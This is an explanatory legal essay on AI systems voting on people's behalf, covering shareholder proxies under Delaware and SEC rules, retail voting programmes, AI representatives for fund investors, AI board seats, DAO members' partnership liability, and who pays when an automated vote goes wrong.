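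Ana's pension is in an index fund, which owns the shares and so has the votes. The fund's board usually leaves the voting to an investment adviser, the firm that manages the fund's money. The firm may buy recommendations from a proxy adviser such as ISS or Glass Lewis, and may let the proxy adviser's system fill in the ballots unless someone at the firm objects.

An AI could fill in Ana's form, take over the proxy adviser's research or tell the fund what its investors want, and each use raises different legal difficulties.

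### What Delaware leaves open

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder may authorise "another person or persons" to act as proxy. Delaware's code defines a person to include companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but not software. Ana therefore couldn't name her AI as her proxy, but she could name the company that runs it. The statute doesn't regulate how a proxy holder decides how to vote, so if Ana agreed, the company could let a model choose every vote.

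Federal rules make this difficult on a large scale. A provider that asked thousands of shareholders to appoint it would be soliciting proxies, and would generally have to file its own proxy statement. The rules are much lighter for a firm that only gives advice.

It would be simpler for the AI to fill in the broker's form from Ana's account. The broker would still forward the vote, and the AI would hold no proxy. If a court treated the AI as a tool, the voting instruction would be Ana's.

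Delaware has already dealt with shareholders voting through technology. In *Parshalle v. Roy* (1989), shareholders called a toll-free number, and a service turned their calls into printed proxies. The Court of Chancery rejected the proxies because nothing on them showed that they were genuine. The legislature then changed the statute to accept electronic proxies that come with information showing that the shareholder authorised them. A login record might meet that test for a vote by Ana's AI, but it would not show whether she had wanted a yes or a no.

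A Delaware proxy expires after three years unless it provides for a longer period. Ana could therefore give a provider a mandate of more than three years, but she would have to specify the period in the proxy. A shareholder can usually revoke a proxy before it expires.

### What an investment adviser owes its clients

Advisers who vote for clients have less freedom than Ana, because they owe those clients a fiduciary duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, restated this duty on 2 December 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. The duty of care requires an adviser to understand the client's objectives, vote in the client's best interest and investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser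 to disclose conflicts of interest and obtain the client's informed consent to them.

The SEC sets out these duties without mentioning AI, and they don't depend on who or what produced a recommendation. If a model invented a director's attendance record and the adviser relied on it to vote without checking it, the adviser could hardly claim to have investigated properly. The SEC also expects advisers to review how a proxy advisory firm handles its conflicts of interest, and it would make sense for them to review AI suppliers in the same way. An adviser using OpenAI's models to decide how to vote at Microsoft's annual meeting, for example, should consider that Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI.

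An adviser and its client can also agree that the adviser won't vote at all, will only abstain or will vote only on certain matters. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two further options in the guidance. With mirror voting, the adviser splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. With pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose a voting policy, and the adviser divides the votes accordingly.

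These options can affect the result of a vote. A Delaware merger usually needs a majority of all the company's shares, not just of those voted. Suppose an index fund owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other shareholders vote 45 to 15 in favour. If the fund doesn't vote, the merger fails because it has only 45 yes votes. Mirror voting adds 15 yes votes, so the merger passes. An abstention helps the meeting reach a quorum, the minimum attendance it needs, but has the same effect on the merger as a no vote.

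On 3 December the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, spoke about the guidance at the New York City Bar Association. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said that advisers stay responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisory firms and urged them to rely less on any single source of advice. The article reports no remarks about AI, but a model that many advisers shared would also be a single source of advice.

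Brian Daly, the head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, discussed AI in a January speech, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) reproduces. He imagined an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with an adviser's values and recommend votes almost for free. He said that AI, done right, "enhances—not replaces—human judgment", and that agents need training, their output needs review, and advisers must be able to explain and audit their use.

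Daly was giving his own view, not making a rule, and he did not specify how thorough the review should be. Earlier in the speech he complained that advisers let a proxy adviser's recommendations become their default, and that overriding a default takes effort. An AI's recommendations could easily become a default too, especially if one employee must review several hundred a week. Daly also asked why an adviser votes at all if voting is so burdensome that it needs extensive outside help, and an adviser who voted less often would have less need of AI.

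JPMorgan has gone further than most in replacing proxy advisers. Mondaq's *New Proxy Advisor Developments*, citing a January Wall Street Journal report, describes the bank's plan to use a platform called Proxy IQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The platform sends recommendations to portfolio managers, so it replaces the proxy adviser but not the manager.

An adviser that brings this work in-house loses one way to keep its own conflicts of interest out of its votes. Advisers once hired proxy firms partly for that purpose, with encouragement from SEC letters that the agency has since withdrawn. A bank that lends to a company and also votes its clients' shares in that company can't remove the conflict by using its own software.

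### Standing instructions that follow the board

Even without AI, companies already collect votes from people who haven't read the proposals. Their retail voting programmes let individual investors give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends.

Federal rules normally stop a company from collecting a proxy that covers more than one meeting. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) explains that in September 2025 SEC staff told ExxonMobil they would not recommend enforcement under those rules if it ran a programme that collected such proxies. They did this in a "no-action letter", which tells a company how the staff will respond to a plan but doesn't formally approve it.

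ExxonMobil's investors can apply the instruction to every vote, or exclude contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* that the company must send investors a reminder every year. Before a contested election or major transaction, it must also notify anyone who chose to include such votes. An investor can leave the programme for free, but leaving affects only meetings for which ExxonMobil hasn't yet filed its final proxy statement. After that filing, she has to vote herself to override the instruction for that meeting.

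The programme submits standing votes after ExxonMobil files its proxy statement but before shareholders receive it, so an investor who enrolled two years ago has voted before she could read what the vote is about. Unlike an AI proxy, the programme does not predict her view of the particular proposal.

State law also affects how long a standing instruction can last. According to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), ExxonMobil could rely on New Jersey law, which allows standing instructions that never expire. A Delaware company would have to make sure its form provides for a period longer than three years.

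Goldman Sachs, a Delaware company, received its own letter on 28 September 2026. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) notes that about a third of the votes cast at Goldman the year before went against $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and that holders of about a quarter of its shares didn't vote. Individual investors own roughly 30 per cent of the bank, and current employees and former partners hold more than 7.6 per cent.

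Enrolling employees raises the same worry as letting an employer check workers' ballots. Under the terms in the SEC's *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), the bank may not suggest that enrolling is a condition of employment, and enrolment must not affect anyone's pay or promotion. Goldman must also remind all participants every year which instruction they chose and how to cancel or override it.

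The main argument for these programmes is that they raise turnout. Hunter reports that individual investors vote about 30 per cent of their shares, while institutions vote about 77 per cent. The individuals who do vote tend to side with management, so a company can plausibly argue that it is only making it easier for the rest to vote the same way.

The effect on a close vote could still be large. In a company with 100 shares, of which individuals own 30 and institutions 70, those rates of turnout would give individuals 9 votes and institutions about 54. If individuals voted 7 to 2 for a bonus plan and institutions voted 32 to 22 against it, the plan would lose by 34 to 29. If a third of the individuals' 21 unused votes were then cast through a retail voting programme, all for the plan, it would win by 36 to 34 without any of the original voters changing their minds.

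The activist investor James McRitchie called the version that the SEC staff cleared "blatantly one-sided". He would rather let people base their instructions on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. His objection is strong because, although enrolment is voluntary, a company that makes voting easier only for its supporters raises turnout on one side. On 8 October, SEC staff confirmed that companies don't have to offer a standing instruction to vote against the board. They also said that a programme could, with some caveats, let investors follow a third party's recommendations. A company might therefore be able to let its investors follow an AI's advice.

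Tesla received a letter the day after Goldman did, and the letter's terms are open to any company that copies Tesla's programme. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, noted that the letter came before a possible vote on a merger with SpaceX. But the programme may not decide that vote. According to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026), the standing instructions don't apply to Tesla's 2026 annual meeting, and they exclude contested board elections and certain transactions.

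EconoTimes also describes a service from the shareholder group As You Sow, which recommends votes that investors can review, change or reject. The group has asked the trading app Robinhood to consider letting customers use independent services like this. An independent service seems a better model for an AI proxy, because the adviser isn't the company whose pay plan is on the ballot.

Hunter reports that few investors used the retail programmes in the 2026 season of annual meetings, so the programmes' effect on results is still unknown.

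The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes to let companies use their own discretion more often when they vote shareholders' proxies on proposals that come before a meeting but aren't in the company's proxy materials. A shareholder could opt out, but would have to know about the change. State law and companies' own rules would also determine which shareholder proposals get onto the ballot, so an AI proxy for shareholders might have fewer of them to vote on.

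### An AI representative for each fund investor

Standing instructions don't help Ana with her pension, because the fund has the votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each investor in a fund an AI representative that learns the investor's views and estimates how they would vote. The fund would then combine these estimates, weighted by how much money each investor has in the fund:

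support = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

Here v₁ is the first investor's share of the fund's money, π₁ is the estimated chance that this investor supports the proposal, and so on for all n investors. The representatives could leave each chance as it is or round it to yes or no. The fund could then split its votes in proportion to the total or cast them all with the majority.

Those choices can reverse the fund's vote, as an example with three investors shows.

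| Investor | Share of the fund | Chance of support | Contribution to the total | Contribution after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Ben | 30% | 90% | 27% | 30% |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% | 40% |

If the fund follows the majority, it votes yes without rounding and no with rounding. Rounding is probably better here, because Ana holds most of the money and is more likely to oppose the proposal than support it. Rounding would be much worse in a fund with a million equal investors who each had a 55 per cent chance of supporting the proposal. It would show unanimous support, while the unrounded total would correctly give about 55 per cent if the estimates were well calibrated and the model didn't make the same mistake about everyone.

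The proposal fits existing law better than it may seem. The representatives tell the fund what its investors want, but the fund or its adviser still votes the shares. This is a form of pass-through voting, and it doesn't require any software to become a "person" under Delaware law.

Few investors have used the existing forms of pass-through voting, which is one reason to want AI representatives. Only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot, which let them pick a ready-made voting policy. An investor who supports climate proposals in general but not in the industry where she works would find no policy that matched her views.

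Almazora reports that 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion were taking part by the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. The programme also expanded from a few funds to 32, so these figures don't show how much the proportion of eligible investors taking part has risen. Weighted by money, 38 per cent of the choices were for following company boards and 28 per cent were for the funds' own policy. The investors who made these choices may be content to leave the details to others. Or they may have found the remaining policies no closer to their views, in which case AI representatives would add more.

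Fulay, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and their co-authors also describe the law on fiduciary responsibility for AI voting as uncertain, and note that people find it hard to contest an algorithm's decisions. They favour "glass box" systems, which disclose the criteria they use so that people can challenge and correct mistakes. This disclosure would help an investor notice an error, but it doesn't settle who would have to correct it.

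The SEC's guidance partly answers the question, because an adviser that keeps the power to vote also keeps its duties. But the adviser's client is normally the fund, not Ana. If her representative reported a yes when she wanted a no, the adviser could misstate her opinion and still vote in the fund's best interest. Her opinion would matter legally only if the fund adopted pass-through voting as its policy and described to investors how the software works.

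The paper also calls AI representatives "incorruptible", which goes too far. They would learn about each proposal largely from a proxy statement written by the company's own management, and a company could word it to influence the models reading it.

### When many investors follow one adviser

Some funds already vote almost automatically. John Matsusaka and Chong Shu call this "robo-voting". Their 2024 study of 65 million mutual fund votes found that about a third of funds did it in 2021, most of them by following the proxy adviser ISS. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites their work as a warning that automated voting can reinforce existing biases instead of bringing in more points of view.

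A fund that always agrees with ISS may still be using its own judgment, because it may have hired ISS for sharing its views. A 2016 study by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen separated ISS's influence from this kind of agreement in votes on executive pay. ISS examined pay more closely at companies whose returns to shareholders had fallen below a cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff were much like those just above it, but they received more negative recommendations. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation itself reduced support by about 25 percentage points.

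AI could weaken this influence if each adviser built its own system, as JPMorgan has done, or gave a model its own clients' objectives. But if most advisers used the same model with similar prompts, the model's developer could become as influential as ISS is now, without meaning to advise anyone on voting.

Following the same advice might also create a duty to disclose. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it, and investors who act together as a group have to add up their holdings. An executive order of December 2025 told the SEC to consider when advisers who use the same proxy adviser form such a group, and Daly repeated the concern in his speech. *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* (Asaro, Altman and Daniel) describes Daly's wider worry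 that advisers have defaulted to automated voting instead of judging what is best for their clients.

Twenty advisers that each own 0.3 per cent of a company together hold 6 per cent, enough to trigger the rule if they counted as a group. But a group normally involves some kind of joint action. Advisers who buy the same report and each decide to follow it haven't agreed on anything with one another, any more than newspaper readers have when they vote for the candidate their paper endorses. Applying the rule to them would extend it considerably.

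The case would be stronger against AI proxies that bargain. In the Stanford class, software agents made binding deals to trade votes. If the proxies of two large investors did this with real shares, they could, before anyone at either firm noticed, create the agreement that is missing when investors merely follow the same advice. A provider might also have to make its own disclosure if it had discretion over more than 5 per cent of the votes, even if it owned no shares, because the rules cover the power to vote shares as well as ownership.

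### AI in the boardroom

Directors have much less room to delegate. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a "natural person", which excludes companies as well as software. Directors also can't vote by proxy, and the Court of Chancery applied that rule in *In re Acadia Dairies* in 1927. A shareholder may vote purely in her own interest, but a director owes duties to the company, which is entitled to her own judgment after she has heard the other directors. Ana could therefore send a provider to the shareholders' meeting, but if she sat on the board, she couldn't send even another director to vote for her.

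Like a legislator, a director could still follow an AI's advice and cast a valid vote in person. That vote could still breach her duty, and her conduct would be harder to defend if she had simply copied the AI's answer. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. They hadn't seen the merger agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price.

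Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from another "person" whom the company chose carefully and the directors reasonably believe to be an expert. An AI isn't a person in this sense, so a director who relies on its answer alone may not have that protection. She would be safer if a finance officer or an outside consultant used the AI, checked the analysis and presented it to the board. The directors could then question someone who understood how the figures were produced.

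Some organisations outside the United States have announced AI board members. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, said that a system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. This is hard to reconcile with Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, under which only natural persons can be directors and directors may not delegate the role. The fund also operates under a special law, which could give the appointment a legal basis that other Kazakh companies lack. But the announcement doesn't establish that SKAI's vote would count if it were needed to break a tie among the human directors.

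In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. The firm later said VITAL had only observer status.

In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. The system could analyse data and contribute to discussions but had no vote. A Delaware company could do the same without any change in the law, as long as the system kept the board's papers confidential and the directors still made up their own minds.

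## Can voting through an AI make a person liable for what the group does?

A shareholder in a company usually has limited liability, which means she can lose only what she paid for her shares. The company is a separate legal person and owes its own debts. If Ana paid $400 for ten shares and the company goes bankrupt owing millions, she loses $400, however she or her AI proxy voted.

People who never set up a company may not have this protection. Under California's Corporations Code, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". The partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect an entire debt from any one of them. Suppose 1,000 equal partners owe $1 million, or $1,000 each. If the creditor can find only ten of them, those ten may have to pay $100,000 each and then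 try to recover most of it from the other 990.

An unincorporated association is a group that pursues a common purpose without forming a company. If it seeks profit, American courts generally treat its members like partners, who owe the group's debts even if they voted against taking them on. If it doesn't, agency law applies, and a member is usually liable only for acts she authorised, took part in or later approved, though several states protect members further. If Ana's housing association were an unincorporated nonprofit, a member whose AI voted to hire the roofers might have authorised the contract, while a member whose AI voted no might not have.

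Most of the recent disputes concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's members hold tokens, digital units on a blockchain that anyone can usually buy, and members with more tokens have more votes. If a proposal passes, programs stored on the blockchain, called smart contracts, can carry it out by moving money or changing the DAO's software. An AI can easily vote in a DAO because the blockchain checks only that the vote carries the right digital signature. But many DAOs run businesses without registering as companies, so their members may lack limited liability.

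### Two cases about one DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned a company, bZeroX, whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 they handed control to a DAO, first called bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO. Kistner said on a public call that if regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do", because they had given everything to the community.

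The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, found that the platform was operating illegally in a September 2022 settlement order, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*. The company and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC held the founders liable for the company's conduct because they had controlled the company. For the period after the handover, it relied on their votes. It reasoned that anyone who votes tokens "to affect the outcome" has voluntarily joined the group that runs the business, and that members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts. The law firm Skadden (2022) pointed out that the CFTC did not distinguish between kinds of vote.

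One of the agency's commissioners objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* (2022), which covered the enforcement actions against the company, its founders and the DAO. Mersinger imagined two token holders, A and B, and a proposal unrelated to obeying the law. If A votes on it and B doesn't, only A becomes liable for the DAO's violations, "possibly unknowingly". Mersinger thought this would discourage people from voting, including those who wanted the DAO to follow the law. She would have held the founders liable for aiding and abetting, which requires a person to know about the wrongdoing and intentionally assist it.

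The CFTC also sued the DAO itself and delivered the court papers through the help chat and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this method in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022). He did not decide whether a person can become liable merely by voting. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so he took the CFTC's well-pleaded facts as true in his default judgment, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and granted the CFTC's request to have the DAO's website removed.

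That judgment is against the DAO and doesn't require any individual voter to pay. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that a default judgment carries limited weight as precedent. Orrick had described the token holders as sharing the objective of governing the DAO, but Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* finds it unclear whether he meant that description to define who is liable.

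Nineteen users of the same DAO, who had lost $1.7 million between them, brought a negligence suit against people they considered its members. In November 2021 a hacker had emailed one of the DAO's developers a Word document containing malware, obtained his private key and stolen about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the plaintiffs alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

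In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the claim proceed against Kistner and two investors. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he decided only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true. He found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership, because token holders could vote on how to run the business and could share out its assets. He then treated anyone who held a token as a partner. The defendants objected that this would expose every holder to unlimited personal liability. Burns replied that the people behind the DAO had chosen not to register it as an entity with limited liability.

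The Reuters columnist Alison Frankel (2023), in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law*, concluded that his reasoning applies to everyone who was eligible to vote in 2021. On that view, Mersinger's holder B is as exposed to liability as holder A.

### Lido and the size of a holding

Lido DAO pools its users' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and uses it as a deposit for the computers that confirm transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Lido keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities, and he sued four investment firms as its partners.

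In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled on motions to dismiss. He rejected the argument that Lido was only software, since the complaint described a treasury, votes and more than 70 employees. Samuels proposed a narrower test than the one in the bZx case, under which the partners are holders with "the capacity to meaningfully participate" in the business. Three of the firms plausibly met it:

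- Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had guided Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly, which Chhabria found a closer call, had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens.

Chhabria dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged only that it had bought an unknown quantity of tokens, that Lido valued its expertise and that one of its founders had praised Lido. One critic quoted by DL News warned that under the ruling even posting in a forum could make someone liable. Robot Ventures' dismissal suggests that a little public enthusiasm isn't enough, but Chhabria did not settle who counts as a partner. He said that the evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that includes everyone who has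 voted or holds a token.

*Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports a September 2025 ruling in the Lido case that any right to take the dispute to private arbitration had lapsed, because nobody raised it until the case had run for many months. The ruling did not decide who Lido's partners are.

| Case | Who is liable | Stage | Effect of a small holder's AI voting |
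|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki (the CFTC's theory) | Holders who have voted | Settlement with the founders; default judgment against the DAO | Could make her liable |
| bZx | Every holder | Motion to dismiss | None, because she is already exposed |
| Lido (Samuels's theory) | Holders able to participate meaningfully | Motion to dismiss | Probably little |

### A vote cast while the holder sleeps

No court appears to have decided whether a vote cast by software makes a token holder liable for the group's acts, so the following is an inference from these three cases. Suppose Ana owns $200 of tokens in a for-profit DAO with no legal entity. She tells an AI proxy to vote them, and it votes for a new logo. A month later, a hacker steals $1 million from the DAO's customers, who sue its members.

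Under the bZx ruling, Ana was exposed to liability as soon as she bought the tokens. Under Samuels's theory, she probably isn't a partner, because $200 of tokens gives her no real influence, and having an AI vote on every proposal doesn't change that. If the AI also drafted proposals and argued for them in the forum under her name, she would look a little more like the firms that remained defendants.

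The AI matters most under the CFTC's theory, because the logo vote turns Ana from holder B into holder A. She could argue that she did not take part "voluntarily" because she was asleep. That argument is weak if a court treats the proxy as her tool, unless her wallet app had switched on AI voting without telling her.

Not knowing about the logo vote probably wouldn't help Ana either. People can form a partnership without intending to, and the customers would be suing over the theft, not the logo. But ignorance would be a good defence under Mersinger's alternative, because Ana can't intentionally assist wrongdoing she knows nothing about.

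The timing of the vote could matter more than its subject. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, worries that people who buy tokens could take on the DAO's old liabilities. California's partnership law reduces this risk, because a new partner isn't personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before she joined. If voting makes Ana a member, she joins when her AI first votes. She would be exposed to liability for the theft if it happened after that vote, but not if it happened before. The CFTC's order doesn't explain how a voter stops being a member, so she can't be sure that switching the AI off would protect her from later debts.

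Customers are unlikely to sue Ana first. In all three cases the targets were the DAO, its founders or its investors. But Chhabria noted that partners who pay a judgment can seek contributions from the others. Small holders are often hard to find because a blockchain account doesn't have to show a name. If an AI provider knows its users' names, a court could make them easier to find by ordering it to hand over its records.

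Even a small risk of liability may not be worth taking for votes that rarely decide anything. If Ana had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay $100,000, her expected loss would be $10, or 5 per cent of what her tokens are worth. An AI proxy saves her the time it takes to vote but does not reduce this expected loss.

The CFTC's settlement forbids Bean and Kistner to vote any Ooki tokens they own or control. If either had forgotten to turn off an AI proxy, its next vote would probably have broken the agreement, even if he didn't know about the vote.

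### How one AI delegate votes

Token holders can also delegate their votes to an account that an AI controls. The blockchain then records the vote under the AI's account, so a holder could argue that she didn't vote. The CFTC's order doesn't cover delegation, but the agency might answer that delegating votes is another way to affect the outcome.

DeGov's *Agent Voting* (2025) describes one such delegate. When someone makes a proposal, the DeGov Agent posts a summary on the social network X, with a poll offering "for", "against" and "abstain". After the poll closes, the agent weighs the result at 40 per cent, and the comments on X and the votes already on the blockchain at 30 per cent each. It is designed to look for bots and fake accounts, and to give extra weight to influential commenters. If opinion on X conflicts sharply with the votes on the blockchain, the agent abstains. Otherwise it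 votes for the option with majority support, gives itself a confidence score from 1 to 10 and publishes its reasons.

None of these inputs is the holder's own opinion, so two holders who disagree about a proposal get the same vote, much as investors do in a fund that uses mirror voting. Seventy per cent of the weight comes from a poll on X, which people can answer without owning any tokens. A holder could therefore become a member of the DAO, in the CFTC's sense, through a vote that outsiders largely decided.

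DeGov's documentation describes no way to override a single vote. The Compound voting software that bZx DAO adapted fixes each account's voting power when voting opens. A holder who took back her delegation after that could vote for herself only on later proposals. The DeGov Agent votes late, after its poll has closed, so under such a rule she would learn the agent's choice too late to change it. Some newer voting software lets holders override a delegate.

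DeGov gives no figures for how many people use its agent. *Toward Web 4.0*, which reviewed 118 academic papers and 20 industry projects in 2026, found only isolated work on AI taking part in blockchain governance. AI delegates therefore seem rare, although a holder can connect an AI to her own account without telling anyone.

### Legal wrappers

A DAO can protect its members by becoming a legal entity, often called a legal wrapper. According to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming already had laws limiting liability for DAOs when Burns ruled in 2023.

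In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it can't pay out profits as dividends. The association owes its own debts, and a member doesn't owe them merely because she belongs to it or votes. West Virginia has a similar law. As nsnodes, in *Nodes Digest #25*, summarises it, smart contracts and approved proposals count as the association's rules, and the association continues as members come and go. A California bill for such associations failed, according to Cal Corporate Law's *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*

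A Wyoming DUNA might still protect its members in a California court. As Burns noted in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, California's partnership law doesn't treat an association formed under another state's comparable statute as a partnership. No court appears to have tested this argument for a DUNA.

A nonprofit association doesn't suit every DAO. Samuels alleged that Lido's founders planned to distribute its revenue to token holders, which a nonprofit association couldn't do. A DAO with that plan would need a limited liability company (LLC) or another form that allows profits.

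The wrapper also has to cover the DAO itself. Lido's founders set up legal entities, but these ran a website and disclaimed any control over the DAO, so they didn't defeat the partnership claim. Bean and Kistner argued that their LLCs protected them, but Burns disagreed because the users were suing Bean and Kistner as token holders. An LLC that held the tokens would probably have been the partner in their place. Ana could set one up for her own tokens, but the fees might well exceed the tokens' $200 value.

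Even a well-designed wrapper doesn't protect members from liability for their own wrongdoing. If Ana told her AI to vote for a plan that she knew was fraudulent, she could be liable for helping to carry it out. If the AI chose the plan while she slept, and she had no reason to suspect fraud, she would have a good defence. A regulator could still fine the DAO, and if the fine emptied its treasury, her tokens could lose their value.

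## Who is legally liable when an AI casts the wrong vote?

In 2013 an automated system used by the investment manager T. Rowe Price voted about 31 million of its clients' shares in the computer maker Dell the wrong way, a mistake that cost the firm up to $194 million. A group led by Dell's founder was offering $13.75 a share for the company, a price T. Rowe thought far too low. Delaware law lets shareholders who don't vote for a merger ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, a procedure called appraisal.

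*In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (Laster, 2016) explains how the vote went wrong. T. Rowe's system automatically filled in a yes vote for any merger that management supported. In July a specialist changed the Dell vote to no. Dell postponed the meeting three times, and each time the specialist checked that the no was still in place. In September ISS's system, which passed on T. Rowe's votes, created a new record for the meeting and deleted the old instruction. T. Rowe's system filled in yes again, and nobody checked. Laster, a Delaware judge, ruled that the funds had voted for the merger and so had no right to an appraisal.

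Later that month the court set the fair value at $17.62 a share. T. Rowe Price (2016) announced that it would pay its clients the difference plus interest. The difference on 31 million shares is about $120 million before interest.

This system was much simpler than an AI proxy, but an AI proxy could make the same mistake. The case is unusual because the clients could put a figure on their loss, and because they lost their right to an appraisal through how their own shares were voted, whether or not those votes decided the merger. Ana has neither advantage when her proxy votes yes to the repair levy.

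### Causation and damage

A person who sues for compensation normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. The levy would have passed without Ana's mistaken yes, so she can't show that the error caused her bill.

Now suppose that 60 proxies from one provider share a fault and vote no for members who favour the levy. The yes votes fall from 520 to 460, and the levy fails. Correcting any one of the 60 votes would raise the total only to 461, so no single error decided the result. But the levy would have passed without the shared fault, so a court could find that the provider's faulty proxies caused the levy to fail.

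Each error would matter more if there were fewer of them. With exactly 20 errors, the count would be 500 to 500, and correcting any one of them would make the levy pass. California courts ask whether a fault was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test that usually gives the same answer as the but-for test but gives them some discretion when several causes overlap. The errors could also be hard to prove, because in a secret ballot the provider's logs may be the only evidence of how the 60 proxies voted.

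Ana must also show damage that the law compensates, and losing a say in a decision seldom qualifies. If a provider breaks its contract but she loses no money, she can usually recover only a token sum. *Ashby v White*, an English case from the early 1700s, is an exception. The House of Lords allowed Matthew Ashby's claim for damages after an official refused to let him vote for parliament, even though his preferred candidates won. But an official who turns away a voter is very different from a company whose software makes a mistake in a private ballot.

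European data protection law may offer Ana more, because it can compensate her for distress as well as financial loss. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), a man was upset that Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to label him a likely supporter of a political party. The EU's Court of Justice held that he had to prove actual damage, not just a breach of the rules, but that the damage didn't have to be serious. Ana could make a similar claim if her provider broke its duty to keep her data accurate by recording a false political opinion about her.

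### Claims against each party

Ana's neighbours might try to sue her for her proxy's vote. In California, a law called AB 316 would bar her from arguing in her defence that the software acted on its own. The law, announced in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. That could include Ana, her provider, the company that trained the model, and an association that used AI to count the votes.

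AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. The neighbours would also need a legal ground for suing, such as negligence, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as a lack of ordinary care that injures another person. Negligence would be hard to establish against Ana, because members are normally free to vote selfishly, carelessly or not at all. She probably owes her neighbours nothing for a foolish vote by her software if she would owe them nothing for casting the same vote herself.

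The law also makes some people liable for wrongs that others commit, as employers often are for their employees. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that it is difficult to apply this kind of liability to an autonomous AI, which isn't a legal person. A simpler obstacle with votes is that somebody must have committed a wrong, and voting against a neighbour's interests usually isn't one.

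Ana is more likely to sue than to be sued. If her provider promised to follow her instructions and didn't, she can claim for breach of contract, but the contract may limit what she can recover. For example, ISS had promised to vote a set share of T. Rowe's ballots accurately, and the agreed remedy for missing that target through its own error was a credit against ballot fees. If Ana pays $5 a month, a similar clause might get her a few dollars back.

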